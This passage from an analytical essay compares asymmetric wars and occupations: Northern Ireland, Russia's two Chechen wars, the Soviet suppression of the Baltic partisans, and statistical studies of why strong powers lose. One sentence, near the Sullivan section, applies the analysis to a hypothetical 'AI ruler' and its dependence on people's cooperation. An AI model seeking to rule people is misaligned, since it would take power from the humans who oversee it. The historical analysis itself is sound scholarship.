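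The other problem was what would happen after Britain left. Protestants made up more than 60 per cent of Northern Ireland's population, while settlers were about 10 per cent in Algeria and 4 per cent in Rhodesia. France could hand Algeria to a movement that most people there supported, but Britain could not do the same in Northern Ireland. In May 1974 a strike by Protestant workers brought down a power-sharing government of unionists and nationalists, which showed that unionists could make the place ungovernable. Mack thought unionists would probably succeed in ruling alone if Britain left. He treated this as a possible result of withdrawal, but British ministers saw the likely civil war as a strong reason not to withdraw. The IRA also lacked the united support that Mack expected an occupation to create. Until after the war, most Catholic nationalists voted for a party that opposed the IRA's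 violence.

What France and Britain said about their interests was a poor guide to whether they would stay. France left Algeria despite having called it French soil. Britain stayed in Northern Ireland even though Peter Brooke, the minister responsible for it, declared in 1990 that Britain had "no selfish strategic or economic interest" there. In the v/c model, v has to include the harm that leaving would cause, which was probably the largest part of v for Britain.

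The war ended in a compromise. Under the 1998 Good Friday Agreement, Northern Ireland stays in the United Kingdom until a majority there votes to join the Irish Republic. The deal also guaranteed nationalists a share of power, and 71 per cent of voters in Northern Ireland approved it. The army ended its 38-year operation in 2007 but kept a peacetime garrison.

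## Occupiers that stayed in Chechnya and the Baltic states

A theory of why occupiers leave also has to explain why some stay, as they did in Northern Ireland, Chechnya and the Baltic states. Russia gave up Chechnya in 1996 but came back three years later and kept it. Half a century earlier, the Soviet Union defeated guerrillas in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and ruled all three countries until it was falling apart.

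### Two wars against the same opponent

Chechnya is a small, partly mountainous republic on Russia's southern edge. The Russian Empire conquered it in the nineteenth century, and Stalin deported the entire Chechen people to Central Asia in 1944. The survivors returned after his death, and Chechen leaders declared independence in 1991. Most governments regard Chechnya as part of Russia, so the word "occupation" is disputed there, as it is in Northern Ireland. The case is still useful because Russia fought the same people over the same land twice within five years, with opposite results.

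President Boris Yeltsin invaded Chechnya in December 1994, at first with roughly 24,000 troops. Pain (2000), Yeltsin's former adviser on ethnic relations, writes in *The Second Chechen War* that Russian forces controlled more than 90 per cent of the republic by the following May. But Russian officials felt fairly safe in only two small parts of Grozny, the capital, and had to travel between them in armoured vehicles. Many villagers were loyal by day and fought by night, often with weapons that came from Russian soldiers.

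In August 1996 Chechen fighters retook much of Grozny and trapped thousands of Interior Ministry troops there. Russian generals said they could recover the city only by destroying it, and the Kremlin refused. On August 31, according to the Hoover Institution, General Alexander Lebed signed the Khasavyurt accords with the Chechen chief of staff, Aslan Maskhadov. Russia withdrew, and the two sides postponed the question of independence.

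Estimates of Russian military deaths in that war range from about 4,500 (one of Pain's figures) to nearly 6,000 (Cassidy's). The higher estimate is about 0.004 per cent of the Russian population, nearly the share the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan, but Russia lost it in less than two years.

The second war began in August 1999, when the Chechen commander Shamil Basayev and an Arab ally known as Khattab led a raid into the neighbouring Russian republic of Dagestan. In September, bombs in apartment buildings in Moscow and other cities killed about 300 people. The army re-entered Chechnya in October and took Grozny early the next year. *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall 2009) estimates that the guerrilla war that followed tied down nearly 80,000 Russian soldiers and reduced the number of insurgents from at least 10,000 to fewer than 750 by 2005.

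| | 1994–1996 | From 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Russian troops | about 24,000 at first, more later | nearly 80,000 in the guerrilla phase |
| Russian military deaths | about 4,500 to 6,000 in 20 months | at least 5,000, over six years or more |
| Press | open access to both sides | tight control, few reporters |
| Public opinion | two-thirds against a military solution in 1995 | two-thirds in favour in early 2000, divided by 2001 |
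| Chechen allies | few and weak | a Chechen government with its own militias |

So Russia won a war in which it lost about as many soldiers as in the one it had abandoned. If the figures are roughly right, it lost them much more slowly the second time. Pain warned that the security services were understating Russian losses, so the true number may be higher.

### Why Russians supported the second war

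Chechnya had not become more valuable to Russia between the wars. Pain cites surveys from 1998 in which 82 per cent of Russians were either happy for Chechnya to leave or willing to accept it. Thomas notes in *Manipulating the Mass Consciousness* that Yeltsin came close to impeachment over the first war as late as May 1999. By that November, most members of parliament supported a new war.

After the raid on Dagestan and the apartment bombings, Russians came to see the war as a way to protect themselves from attacks at home, rather than a fight to keep a distant province. Kidnapping gangs had already destroyed much of the sympathy Chechens once had in Moscow. Pain stressed that nobody had proved Chechen involvement in the bombings, and some of the Kremlin's critics suspected the Russian security services. A Russian court later convicted two men from another part of the North Caucasus. But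 in the autumn of 1999 most Russians blamed the Chechens, and public support for the war depended on that belief.

Much of Mack's argument rests on the fact that insurgents cannot invade the occupier's home country. They can still attack its population, and depending on how people there respond, an attack can raise v as well as c. In June 1995 Basayev's men seized a hospital in the Russian town of Budyonnovsk and took well over a thousand hostages. The prime minister negotiated with Basayev by telephone, let the attackers go and agreed to peace talks. Russia conceded nothing when Chechen militants took hostages in a Moscow theatre in 2002, where more than 130 hostages died, and at a school in Beslan in 2004, where more than 330 people died.

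The government also benefited from changing its aims gradually. Pain lists four successive goals within five months: repelling the raid, creating a buffer zone, destroying the terrorists, and preserving Russia's territorial integrity. The last had been the unpopular aim of the first war, and the public hardly noticed its return.

### Public opinion and political risk

High support didn't last. Pain predicted that more than half of Russians might turn against a military solution by the summer of 2000 as losses rose. *How Russians Think about Chechnya* (Gerber and Mendelson, 2002) reports a survey of 2,405 people in the autumn of 2001, in which 39 per cent wanted to intensify the war, 37 per cent wanted talks, a ceasefire or withdrawal, and only 6 per cent wanted to carry on as before. Asked to choose the two feelings that news of the war most often gave them, 68 per cent picked alarm at the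 loss of Russian troops and only 4 per cent picked shame at human rights violations by those troops.

Pain was therefore roughly right about public opinion but too hopeful about its effects. Russians tired of the second war, much as Americans had tired of Vietnam, but their government kept fighting.

Control of the press is part of the explanation. In the first war, reporters moved freely across the battlefield and interviewed rebel leaders. *Russia's Chechen Wars 1994-2000* (Oliker 2001) describes mothers who saw the coverage and travelled to Chechnya to take their sons home. Many officers later claimed that the media had prevented a victory. Oliker doubts this because the war was unpopular from the start and 540 generals, officers and sergeants had resigned rather than serve in it. For the second war, the government limited access to the front, made it illegal to visit the rebels' camps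 and set up an information centre to filter the news. Pain adds that many journalists censored themselves because they shared the public's mood.

Gerber and Mendelson conclude that this control prevented strong opposition. Their survey partly supports this, because people alarmed at Russian losses had 59 per cent higher odds of favouring a ceasefire. But most respondents were alarmed despite the censorship, so it probably did more to keep people from organising than to keep them from worrying.

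Elections also mattered. Yeltsin was at risk of losing the election in the summer of 1996 and campaigned on a promise of peace. Vladimir Putin, who became prime minister in August 1999, owed his rapid rise to the war, and Pain thought his popularity might collapse if he halted the army at a buffer zone. Putin became president in 2000 and faced no serious rival at the next election in 2004. Russia fought both Chechen wars and was a more open country in 1996 than in 2004. The two wars therefore support Mack's prediction about closed regimes better than the two Afghan wars do, because the occupiers of Afghanistan also differed in wealth, distance and much else.

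### Shelling and insurgent attacks

Russia had also changed its methods. According to Oliker, the army concluded from the first war that it should avoid street fighting, even though the average soldier was getting less training than before. In 1999 it advanced slowly through the friendlier north, accepted village elders' assurances that no rebels were present, and shelled places that resisted until they surrendered. It besieged and bombarded Grozny for months before attacking on the ground. The Kremlin was now willing to destroy the city to take it, an option it had rejected in 1996.

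Many writers on insurgency expect such methods to backfire by driving survivors to join the rebels. Lyall tested this with 159 Russian artillery strikes on Chechen towns and villages between 2000 and 2005. Armies usually shell places where they expect trouble, so it is hard to tell whether the shelling caused any later violence. Lyall argues that these strikes, however, were close to random. Most came from a base at Shali, whose doctrine was to fire at unpredictable times and places to disrupt enemy movement. The rest came mainly from soldiers at the Khankala base who were drunk or made mistakes.

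Lyall then paired each shelled settlement with one that had not been shelled but was similar in population, poverty, altitude and several other respects, including recent numbers of insurgent attacks and Russian raids. He counted insurgent attacks in the 90 days before and after each strike.

| Average insurgent attacks | 90 days before | 90 days after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelled settlements | 2.11 | 1.50 | −0.61 |
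| Matched settlements | 2.15 | 2.05 | −0.10 |

The difference between the two changes is 0.51 attacks, or 24 per cent of the earlier level in the shelled settlements. The insurgents do not seem to have moved to neighbouring settlements, because attacks within five kilometres of the shelled settlements did not rise relative to the comparison group.

Lyall calls the shelling of civilians abhorrent and a war crime. By the study's estimates, the shelling prevented about 81 attacks and the deaths of about 71 soldiers and allied militiamen. The same strikes killed at least 265 people. An occupier that ignores civilian deaths might consider the shelling a success.

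The result covers only 90 days, and Lyall warns against extending it to the outcome of the war. A family that lost someone might wait years for revenge, though Lyall found that the first attack after a strike was most likely to come within two weeks. Attack counts are also weak evidence of whom the villagers supported. Russia never seriously tried to win people over in Chechnya, so nobody can say whether that would have reduced attacks more.

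The finding also seems to contradict the evidence from Algeria, where early French repression helped the rebels. A threshold could explain both results. Zhukov (2023), using data from Chechnya and 71 countries, finds that repression increases resistance at moderate levels but reduces it at extreme ones, once the government destroys the opposition faster than it can recover. This fits the row for much harsher repression in the v/c table, where the occupied give up sooner. Testing whether brutality wins wars more generally would require a larger sample than one small republic.

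### Chechens against Chechens

Lyall's other study, *Are Coethnics More Effective Counterinsurgents?* (2010), suggests that harsher methods alone did not work. Russian forces regularly carried out "sweeps", in which they surrounded a settlement, checked documents and searched houses for insurgents. Soldiers often robbed, tortured or killed people during them. Some sweeps used only Russian troops, while others used only Chechens fighting on Russia's side. The study found about 40 per cent fewer insurgent attacks after Chechen sweeps than after similar Russian ones. Good Authority's *Ethnic Identity and Insurgent Violence* (2010) adds that attacks rose by 7 per cent after Russian sweeps, and that retaliation came faster.

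Chechen soldiers knew the local families, so they could tell who the insurgents were. They could also make believable threats, typically to kidnap and torture a suspect's relatives if he did not stop fighting. Many had been insurgents themselves, and Lyall acknowledges that this experience may account for part of the effect. He says the evidence that shared ethnicity gave them an advantage is tentative. Commanders chose which troops to send, so these operations were less random than the shelling. If they sent Chechen units to places where the rebels were already losing, the figures would overstate how effective those units were.

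The Chechen forces grew out of a political deal. Akhmad Kadyrov, Chechnya's chief Muslim cleric, had supported the rebels in the first war but opposed the Islamists who became powerful after it. Moscow put him in charge of Chechnya in June 2000. After a bomb killed him in 2004, his son Ramzan gradually took over and became president in 2007. By Lyall's estimate, about 20,000 men changed sides out of disillusionment, greed or fear. There were only about 10,000 to 12,000 insurgents when the second war began in 1999, so many of these men cannot have been active fighters then.

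The Kadyrovs stayed in power, though Pain had been certain that no leader who came to power behind Russian tanks could last, because three had already failed. They lasted partly because the resistance had split. Mack expected occupation to unite the occupied, and in 1994 it did, when feuding Chechens joined forces against the Russians. By 1999 Chechens had spent three years under a weak government of their own, while nationalists and Islamists competed for power.

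Violence declined slowly and unevenly. Moscow officially ended its counter-terrorist operation in April 2009. Over the next 300 days, fighting killed 291 people in Chechnya, twice as many as in the 300 days before, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Upsurge in Violence in Chechnya Since the Counter Terrorism Operation's Official End*. Suicide bombers killed about 40 people on the Moscow metro in March 2010. But Small Wars Journal's *The Other Side of the COIN* reports 525 people killed or wounded in the whole North Caucasus in 2014, and about half as many in 2015. Violence probably fell partly because militants left to fight in Syria.

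Moscow secured this peace by sending large subsidies and giving Ramzan Kadyrov unusual freedom. Sukhov (2015), a journalist who covered the region for years, calls the result an expensive regime that is quasi-colonial in every sense, and argues that Russia has adopted Chechen customs more than the reverse. Many scholars think Chechnya has gained much of the autonomy that the separatists wanted, but *A Perfect Counterinsurgency?* (Ratelle and Souleimanov, 2016) disputes this. Kadyrov has certainly been useful to Moscow. His forces have fought for Russia in Ukraine and helped it recruit, as Youngman describes in *Chechnya's War on Ukraine*.

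Greater resolve explains why Russia went back into Chechnya in 1999 and bore the worst losses of the following winter. It does not explain the next ten years as well, because public support had faded by 2001. By then, the government was less exposed to public opinion and was handing more of the fighting to Chechens, so the war never tested how many more of its own soldiers Moscow was willing to lose. Moscow had also relied on local forces under Najibullah after leaving Afghanistan, but in Chechnya it kept an army in place and did not run out of money.

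### The partisan war in the Baltic states

The Soviet Union had already used local auxiliaries and collective punishment to hold the Baltic states. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had been independent for about twenty years when the Soviet Union annexed them in 1940, after a secret agreement with Nazi Germany. Germany occupied them in 1941, and the Red Army returned in 1944. Tens of thousands of men hid in the forests to avoid conscription or arrest, and many took up arms.

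The war was largest in Lithuania, where about 30,000 partisans were active at the peak in 1945 and perhaps 50,000 took part in total. Latvia and Estonia each had more than 10,000. Early on, some Lithuanian units fought open battles with Soviet troops and lost heavily. The survivors split into small groups, lived in underground bunkers and attacked officials, police and people they accused of collaborating, including several thousand civilians. About 20,000 Lithuanian partisans died, a little under 1 per cent of the country's population and a much larger share than any of the departing occupiers lost in the wars above.

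The partisans, who did not expect to defeat the Red Army by themselves, hoped to hold out until Britain and the United States went to war with the Soviet Union or at least forced it to leave. The two countries' wartime promises of self-determination seemed to imply that they would, and the hope was reasonable in 1946. But the West sent only radio broadcasts and a few dozen agents. British intelligence began landing some of these agents by fast boat in 1949, unaware that Soviet security had penetrated the operation from the beginning. Soviet officers or their agents were often waiting when the boats arrived.

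Infiltration did similar damage inside the three countries. The security services recruited captured partisans as agents, sometimes by threatening their families, and formed false partisan units that met real ones and killed or captured them. Local militias guarded villages and joined the searches. Amnesties drew thousands of other men out of the forest.

The Soviet authorities also removed the people who fed the partisans. In May 1948 they deported about 40,000 people from Lithuania. In March 1949 they deported about 95,000 from the three countries in a few days, most of them women, children and old people. Altogether they sent roughly 200,000 people to Siberia and other remote regions between 1945 and 1953. The deportations frightened the remaining farmers into joining collective farms. In Estonia the share of farms in collectives rose from about 8 per cent to 64 per cent in a month. Farmers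 in collectives had less food to spare for the partisans because the harvest belonged to the state.

The organised resistance was over by 1953, but a few men stayed in hiding much longer. August Sabbe, one of the last in Estonia, died in 1978 while trying to escape the KGB.

The partisans had much at stake and suffered heavy losses, but they could not meet either of Mack's conditions for long. They had no border to retreat across and no supplier. Their enemy had just survived a war that killed some 27 million of its people, and no Soviet newspaper would print the number of policemen killed in Lithuania. Even if the partisans had killed several times as many, probably no one in Moscow could have used those deaths to argue for leaving.

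### How independence returned

Soviet control then held for more than thirty years with little armed resistance. It weakened because Mikhail Gorbachev relaxed censorship in the late 1980s to help reform a failing economy. People in the Baltic republics used the new freedom to discuss the 1939 pact, the deportations and eventually independence. On 23 August 1989, the pact's fiftieth anniversary, as many as two million people joined hands in a line across the three republics, whose total population was about eight million.

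Lithuania declared independence on 11 March 1990. Gorbachev responded with an economic blockade that lasted about ten weeks. In January 1991 Soviet troops attacked the television tower in Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital, and 14 civilians died in the violence. Huge crowds surrounded the parliament to protect it, and the troops did not attack it. Gorbachev denied ordering the operation. Boris Yeltsin, then leader of the Russian republic within the Soviet Union, flew to Estonia and signed agreements supporting the Baltic governments.

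Soviet leaders still had the means to hold the Baltic republics that winter, with large garrisons there and unarmed crowds opposing them. But they lacked the will to kill on the scale of the 1940s, at a time when they needed Western loans and had given up control of Eastern Europe. By August 1991 the means were failing too. Hardliners who wanted to restore control attempted a coup in Moscow that month, but many soldiers and officials would not carry out their orders, and it collapsed in three days. Estonia and Latvia declared full independence during the coup, and the Soviet government recognised all three Baltic states on 6 September.

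### Whether the Baltic peoples outlasted the Soviet Union

The Baltic peoples outlasted the Soviet Union in the sense that they still wanted independence when it collapsed, but they did not wear it down. The partisans had stopped imposing serious losses nearly four decades earlier, and the Soviet economy declined for reasons that had little to do with them. The independence movements exploited this weakness and added to the final crisis, because other republics followed their example and each use of force further split the Soviet leadership.

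Voters in the Central Asian republics overwhelmingly chose to preserve the Soviet Union in March 1991, but the republics were independent by the end of the year. The Soviet collapse was therefore enough to free republics that had hardly resisted. The Baltic states' surviving claim to independence made it possible for them to leave earlier and refuse any new union with Russia.

Several things kept that claim alive for fifty years. Some people could still remember independence in 1990. Families passed on what had happened to deported relatives, and many deportees came home in the 1950s. Soviet schools taught children in their own languages, and each republic had a parliament and a constitution that included a right to secede, though nobody expected to use it. Choirs sang patriotic songs at huge national festivals, and Catholic priests in Lithuania published an underground journal from 1972.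 Abroad, the United States and many other countries never recognised the annexation, and a few Baltic diplomats kept their legations open. None of this caused Moscow much trouble, which may be why it survived.

The claim might not have survived another fifty years. Migration from elsewhere in the Soviet Union had cut the share of ethnic Latvians in Latvia from about three-quarters before the war to 52 per cent in 1989, and the share of ethnic Estonians in Estonia from nearly nine-tenths to just over 61 per cent. Many people had also built careers under a government they expected to be permanent. An occupier that changes the population can weaken the desire for independence while it is still determined to stay.

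The Chechens had held on to their claim too and declared independence in the same year. But the Soviet constitution treated Chechnya as part of the Russian republic, which survived the collapse. Yeltsin withdrew the last combat troops from Estonia and Latvia in August 1994, less than four months before sending his army into Chechnya.

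## What statistics on two centuries of unequal wars show

Famous wars can mislead, because people remember a war like Vietnam partly for its surprising result. To find out how often weaker sides win, Arreguín-Toft compiled a list of wars fought between 1800 and 1998 in which the strong actor had at least five times the weak actor's power. By the same measure, the United States had 49 times North Vietnam's power. Weak actors won nearly 30 per cent of the wars on the list. They won about one in eight in the first half of the nineteenth century and about half after 1950.

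### Arreguín-Toft's case against Mack

Mack thought that a large gap in power produces a large gap in interest. Arreguín-Toft objects that strong states often act as if their survival were at stake when it isn't. Britain did this in 1899, when it went to war with two small Boer republics in southern Africa. British leaders believed that the empire depended on India, India on the sea route around the Cape of Good Hope, and the route on control of the Cape Colony. They therefore felt they had to resist the demands for independence from the two republics further inland. A state that cared little about a territory can also become more resolved once it starts fighting there.

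Arreguín-Toft also objects that Mack doesn't explain why some asymmetric wars last long enough for opposition to build at home while others end quickly. Mack argued that guerrilla strategy prolongs wars, but weak actors don't always use it, and some that do are beaten quickly anyway.

Arreguín-Toft's last objection is that weak actors have won more and more often over time. If unequal power produces unequal resolve, they should win about equally often in any period, provided the power ratio stays the same.

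These objections damage Mack's argument if he meant that a state's interest can be inferred from its power alone. They do less damage to the claim that a war matters less to a side that can survive losing it, as Britain could have survived giving way to the Boers. Changing stakes could also explain the trend. Arreguín-Toft mentions a rival theory that after the Second World War colonised peoples came to see self-determination as the only way to protect their societies, and became more willing to die for it. In the v/c model, that would raise v for the weak side without any change in power.

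### Matching and mismatched strategies

In Arreguín-Toft's own theory, a direct approach targets the enemy's armed forces, and so its capacity to fight, while an indirect approach mainly targets its will to fight. The weak side's indirect approach is guerrilla strategy. The strong side's is what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, including killing civilians, putting them in concentration camps and bombing targets of no military value. He expects the strong side to win when both sides take the same approach and to lose when they take opposite ones.

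| | Weak actor defends in open battle | Weak actor uses guerrilla strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong actor attacks the enemy's forces | Strong actor wins quickly | Weak actor wins a long war |
| Strong actor uses barbarism | Weak actor wins a long war | Strong actor wins |

In open battle, the strong actor can freely use its extra power. Guerrillas avoid that power by refusing to fight on the enemy's terms. Bombing civilians tends to strengthen the will to resist in a country that still has an army and a government to organise its defence, as German bombing did in Britain.

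Barbarism should work better against guerrillas because they depend on sanctuary and friendly civilians, and a ruthless enemy can destroy both. Russia spent almost thirty years fighting the Muslim peoples of the Caucasus in the nineteenth century, and made little headway until it cut down the beech forests its columns had to pass through in Chechnya. It then brought up its heavy artillery and destroyed the mountain strongholds. Guerrillas also leave their families and farms under the enemy's control, so they rely on its restraint. In March 1900 the Boer commanders narrowly decided to fight on as guerrillas, partly because they trusted the British to behave decently, but the British put Boer families in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died.

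To explain the trend, Arreguín-Toft suggests that armies copy what has worked for others in their region. After 1945 the American, European and Soviet armies prepared for fast mechanised war in Europe. Insurgents in places like Algeria and Malaya copied Mao Zedong's long guerrilla war in China. When these forces met, their approaches did not match.

The results support the basic prediction. Strong actors won 76 per cent of the wars in which the approaches matched, while weak actors won 63 per cent of those in which they didn't. Wars with matching approaches lasted 2.69 years on average, and the others lasted 4.86. Even without outside support, weak actors were about three times as likely to win when the approaches differed.

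Arreguín-Toft needs political vulnerability to explain why a long war is bad for the strong actor, as he does in his account of Vietnam. When a quick victory doesn't come, the government can send more troops, which raises the cost, or look incompetent. It may turn to barbarism to save its own soldiers' lives, but that risks a scandal at home or intervention from abroad. His theory therefore adds to Mack's argument more than it replaces it, by explaining when a war lasts long enough for that argument to apply.

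### How much the test can support

The 63 per cent figure depends on only 22 of the 170 wars. Arreguín-Toft reports the percentage of wars with opposite approaches in each half-century, and these work out at 2, 7, 5 and 8 wars. Weak actors won about 14 of the 22. A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, but reclassifying three or four wars would change it a good deal.

Mismatched strategies also explain little of the rise in weak actors' success rate, the trend they were meant to account for. They grew from 5.9 per cent of wars in the first half-century to 22.2 per cent in the last. If weak actors had always won 24 per cent of wars with matching approaches and 63 per cent of the others, this increase would have raised their overall success rate from about 26 per cent to about 33 per cent. It actually rose from about 12 per cent to about 50 per cent, so something else must have changed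 as well. Even if weak actors had won all eight mismatched wars after 1950, most of their victories in that period would have come in other wars.

Some of Arreguín-Toft's coding decisions also favour his theory or the weak side:

- He counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong actor. This builds Kissinger's maxim that the guerrilla wins by not losing into the data. It probably also inflates the figure for recent decades, since wars still going on in 1998 had mostly started after 1950.
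- He counted a bombing campaign as barbarism if the attacker carried on accepting civilian deaths after its own assessments cast serious doubt on whether the bombing worked. A campaign could therefore enter the category that the theory expects to fail partly because it was failing.
- His list records Spain's war in Cuba (1895–98) as a victory for Spain and its war in the Philippines (1896–98) as a defeat, although Spain lost both colonies when the United States defeated it in 1898. He classed the approaches as matching in Cuba and opposite in the Philippines, so both codings agree with his theory.

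The effect of strategy is also hard to separate from the effect of resolve. When strategies changed during a war, Arreguín-Toft usually classified the war by the last combination. A strong actor needs time to discover that its first strategy has failed and try another, and a government with little resolve may withdraw before then. Britain fought the Boers long enough to find a method that worked. If more determined states are more likely to end up with a matching strategy, some of the apparent effect of strategy is due to resolve.

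Research on civil wars raises doubts about whether long wars favour the weak. Balcells and Kalyvas (2017), in *Does Warfare Matter*, compared wars in which rebels fought as guerrillas with wars between two regular armies and wars in which neither side had much of an army. The guerrilla wars lasted significantly longer, but governments tended to win them. Rebels did better in wars between regular armies.

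This seems to contradict Arreguín-Toft, but the governments in these wars were usually fighting at home, so they could not withdraw and keep governing elsewhere. The finding therefore suggests that a long guerrilla war hurts a strong actor mainly when that actor can withdraw.

### Whether brutality wins

Lyall's study of Russian shelling in Chechnya covered one small republic over 90-day periods. *Identifying Cases of Colonial Wars* gives a much wider, though much rougher, view. This appendix combines three earlier datasets, including Arreguín-Toft's, and adds 18 more wars, for a total of 186 colonial wars between 1815 and 2003. It records whether the colonial power carried out mass killing but not who won, though most of the outcomes are well known.

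Colonial powers carried out mass killing in 16 of the listed wars that began before 1945, and they won at least 13. The 16 include the Dutch war in Java, the German campaign against the Herero and Nama in what is now Namibia, and the Italian conquest of Libya. Outside powers carried out mass killing in eight of the listed wars after 1945: Indonesia, Indochina, Madagascar, Algeria, Cameroon, Angola, Mozambique and Afghanistan. The outside power gave up in six, and only France in Madagascar clearly crushed the revolt.

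This comparison can't prove that mass killing stopped working, because governments may turn to it when a war is already going badly. But it counts against the idea that strong states started losing because they became too squeamish. The Netherlands, France, Portugal and the Soviet Union killed on a huge scale after 1945 and still withdrew. Arreguín-Toft thinks barbarism can win a war but will fail afterwards if the aim is long-term political control, and he gives the French victory in Algiers in 1957 as an example. Earlier colonial powers, though, often kept control for decades after killing just as freely. The difference seems to be that people under foreign rule increasingly had outside backers and good reason to think independence was possible.

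### Sullivan's theory of expected and actual cost

The political scientist Patricia Sullivan observes that a strong state usually goes to war only if it thinks winning is worth the lives and money it will take. If the state later gives up without being beaten, the war must have taken more than the state expected, or the state must have come to care less about winning. Sullivan's *War Aims and War Outcomes* (2007) concentrates on the first possibility.

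Let E be the losses a state expects, C the actual losses required to win, and T the most it is willing to accept. The state goes to war if E is less than T, and gives up if C turns out to exceed T. The gap between E and T is what matters, as the example of two invented states shows.

| | Expected cost (E) | Most it will pay (T) | Overrun it can absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with a major interest | 80 | 100 | 25% |
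| State with a minor interest | 10 | 40 | 300% |

The first state has much more resolve, but a smaller overrun, relative to the cost it expected, will make it quit. If both wars cost twice as much as expected, the first state will quit after paying 100, while the second will pay 20 and win. A state with a lot at stake will take on harder wars, so it may not win more often despite its greater resolve.

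Sullivan then argues that how likely governments are to get the cost wrong depends on what they want. A seizure aim is one that a state can achieve and hold by force alone, such as capturing territory or overthrowing a government. A compliance aim requires the other side to change its behaviour, for example by ending its support for rebels or accepting a government it dislikes. Most real aims fall between these extremes.

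An attacker that wants to seize something mainly needs to know how much of the enemy's force it has to destroy. Intelligence agencies can count tanks and soldiers, so the estimate may be roughly right. When the attacker wants compliance, the enemy decides when the war ends, so the effort needed to win depends on how much the enemy is prepared to suffer. The attacker can't observe that, and the enemy may not know either. American officials had a good idea of how many troops North Vietnam had, but were badly wrong about how many it was willing to lose. Resolve should therefore matter most when the strong side needs compliance.

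Sullivan tested this on 122 wars and military interventions since 1945 in which the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia, China, Britain or France fought a weaker opponent. They failed to achieve their main political aim in 39 per cent of these operations. They failed significantly more often when the aim depended on compliance, as the theory predicts. Her model got the result right in about 80 per cent of cases, while always predicting success would have been right in about 61 per cent. However, fitting past wars is easier than forecasting new ones.

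Sullivan also applied the model to Iraq, where the United States overthrew Saddam Hussein within weeks in 2003 and then spent years trying to make Iraqis accept a new government. In 2007 she estimated that this second effort had about a 26 per cent chance of success and would likely last ten years. American troops left after eight years and came back in 2014 to fight Islamic State. The government they had set up survived, but people still disagree about whether the effort succeeded, so the forecast is hard to judge.

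The theory fits the wars in Afghanistan well. The Soviet Union took Kabul in days and the Americans drove out the Taliban in about two months, but neither could get rural Afghans to accept the government it installed. The theory fits Algeria less well. France already held the territory and had largely suppressed the guerrillas, but it left because staying had become too damaging at home.

Whether an aim requires compliance also depends on how far the strong side will go. An occupier that wants land can try to persuade the inhabitants to accept its rule, or it can remove them. The Soviet Union deported people from the Baltic states partly to reduce its need for local cooperation. This matters for an AI ruler too, because people have more leverage over a ruler that needs them to do something.

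### Whether democracies are easier to outlast

Gil Merom's *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2003) argues that democracies lose because they can't bring themselves to be brutal enough to win. A democratic government needs its citizens to serve as soldiers and pay for the war. Some of those citizens, especially in the educated middle class, will object both to the deaths of their own soldiers and to atrocities against the other side. They can vote, publish and protest, so the government has to listen. If it fights with restraint, the war drags on and more of its soldiers die, but harsher methods provoke the people whose support it needs.

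Merom supports this with detailed studies of France in Algeria, Israel in Lebanon and the United States in Vietnam. The argument is plausible for each case, but all three countries were democracies that lost, so these cases cannot show whether dictatorships would have done better.

Lyall (2010), in *Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents*, makes this criticism of the research in general. He adds that democracies usually fight insurgents abroad, as occupiers in wars they chose, while most dictatorships fight rebels at home. If democracies lose more often, the reason could be that they are far from home and can leave.

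To separate the two explanations, Lyall collected data on insurgencies from 1800 to 2005 and matched wars fought by democracies with similar wars fought by other regimes. Democracies were no more likely to lose, and their wars were no shorter.

Lyall's result counts against Mack's prediction that closed regimes hold out longer, at least as a general rule, but it can't rule out an effect in particular circumstances. Dictatorships that fought long wars as distant occupiers, as Portugal did, are fairly rare, so there aren't many good matches for the American war in Vietnam. Still, the result fits the individual cases, which are mixed. Portugal and Russia's second Chechen war support Mack, but the Soviet war in Afghanistan doesn't.

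Other research hasn't settled whether regime type affects who wins. Zhukov complained that the study of regime type and success against insurgents lacked a firm empirical basis. Michael Desch reviewed major wars since 1815, most of them between states, and concluded that "regime type hardly matters". He thought military capabilities, the nature of the conflict and how well established the regime was might explain more.

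According to *Why Democracies Fight Longer Ethno-Territorial Wars*, some studies find that civil wars are shorter under authoritarian governments, while others find no significant difference. The reason may be that authoritarian rule has opposing effects, and the paper describes three. Authoritarian governments could shorten a war by fighting more effectively, or lengthen it by tolerating heavier losses, which gives them less reason to negotiate. They could also find it easier to settle, because leaders who don't answer to voters can offer rebels more. Gorbachev had this freedom over Afghanistan, while successive American presidents worried about who would take the blame for losing there. If these effects roughly cancel out, a study of the average will find no difference even though all three are real.

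Democracies seem to do worse in long wars than in short ones, but it isn't clear that length is the cause. *Democratic victory and war duration* (Nakao, 2026) uses game theory to compare two explanations. The first is that a democratic army fights less well as time passes. The second is that democratic leaders are slow to admit defeat because voters punish them for abandoning a commitment too soon, so a democracy that was losing from the start may fight on for years. Nakao's 2022 draft concluded that both explanations might be true.

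The second explanation also bears on Arreguín-Toft's argument, which treats time as the cause of strong actors' defeats. If governments put off admitting failure, long wars will often end in defeat even when the extra years didn't cause it. The American war in Afghanistan seems to fit this pattern at least partly.

### Mechanised armies and foreign ones

In *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson explain the trend differently. Nineteenth-century soldiers travelled on foot or horseback and got much of their food locally, so they had to deal with villagers every day and learned who lived where and who was helping the rebels. A modern army brings its own supplies, moves in vehicles and spends much of its time guarding the bases and fuel convoys this requires. It knows less about the people around it, so it punishes and rewards the wrong ones and drives some of them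 towards the insurgents.

Lyall and Wilson studied 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. Governments and occupiers won about four in five before the First World War and about two in five afterwards. The more mechanised an army was, the more likely it was to lose. Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division relied heavily on armoured vehicles, while the 101st Airborne had fewer and patrolled more on foot. The 101st learned more about the local population and had more success.

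Comparing the two divisions is useful because both belonged to the same army and fought in the same year, although in different cities with different populations. The long-term data are less convincing. Armies became more mechanised during the same decades that nationalism spread, colonial rule lost its legitimacy and insurgents found superpower backers. As with Mueller's polls, a close match between two trends doesn't show that one caused the other. Lyall and Wilson control for several of these changes, but nationalism and legitimacy are very hard to measure.

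Two of their other results bear more directly on resolve. States were more likely to lose when insurgents had outside support, which fits how sanctuary and foreign weapons helped the Vietnamese and the Afghans. States were also more likely to lose as foreign occupiers than as governments fighting at home. This is probably the best statistical support for Mack, especially alongside Balcells and Kalyvas's finding that governments usually win guerrilla wars in their own countries.

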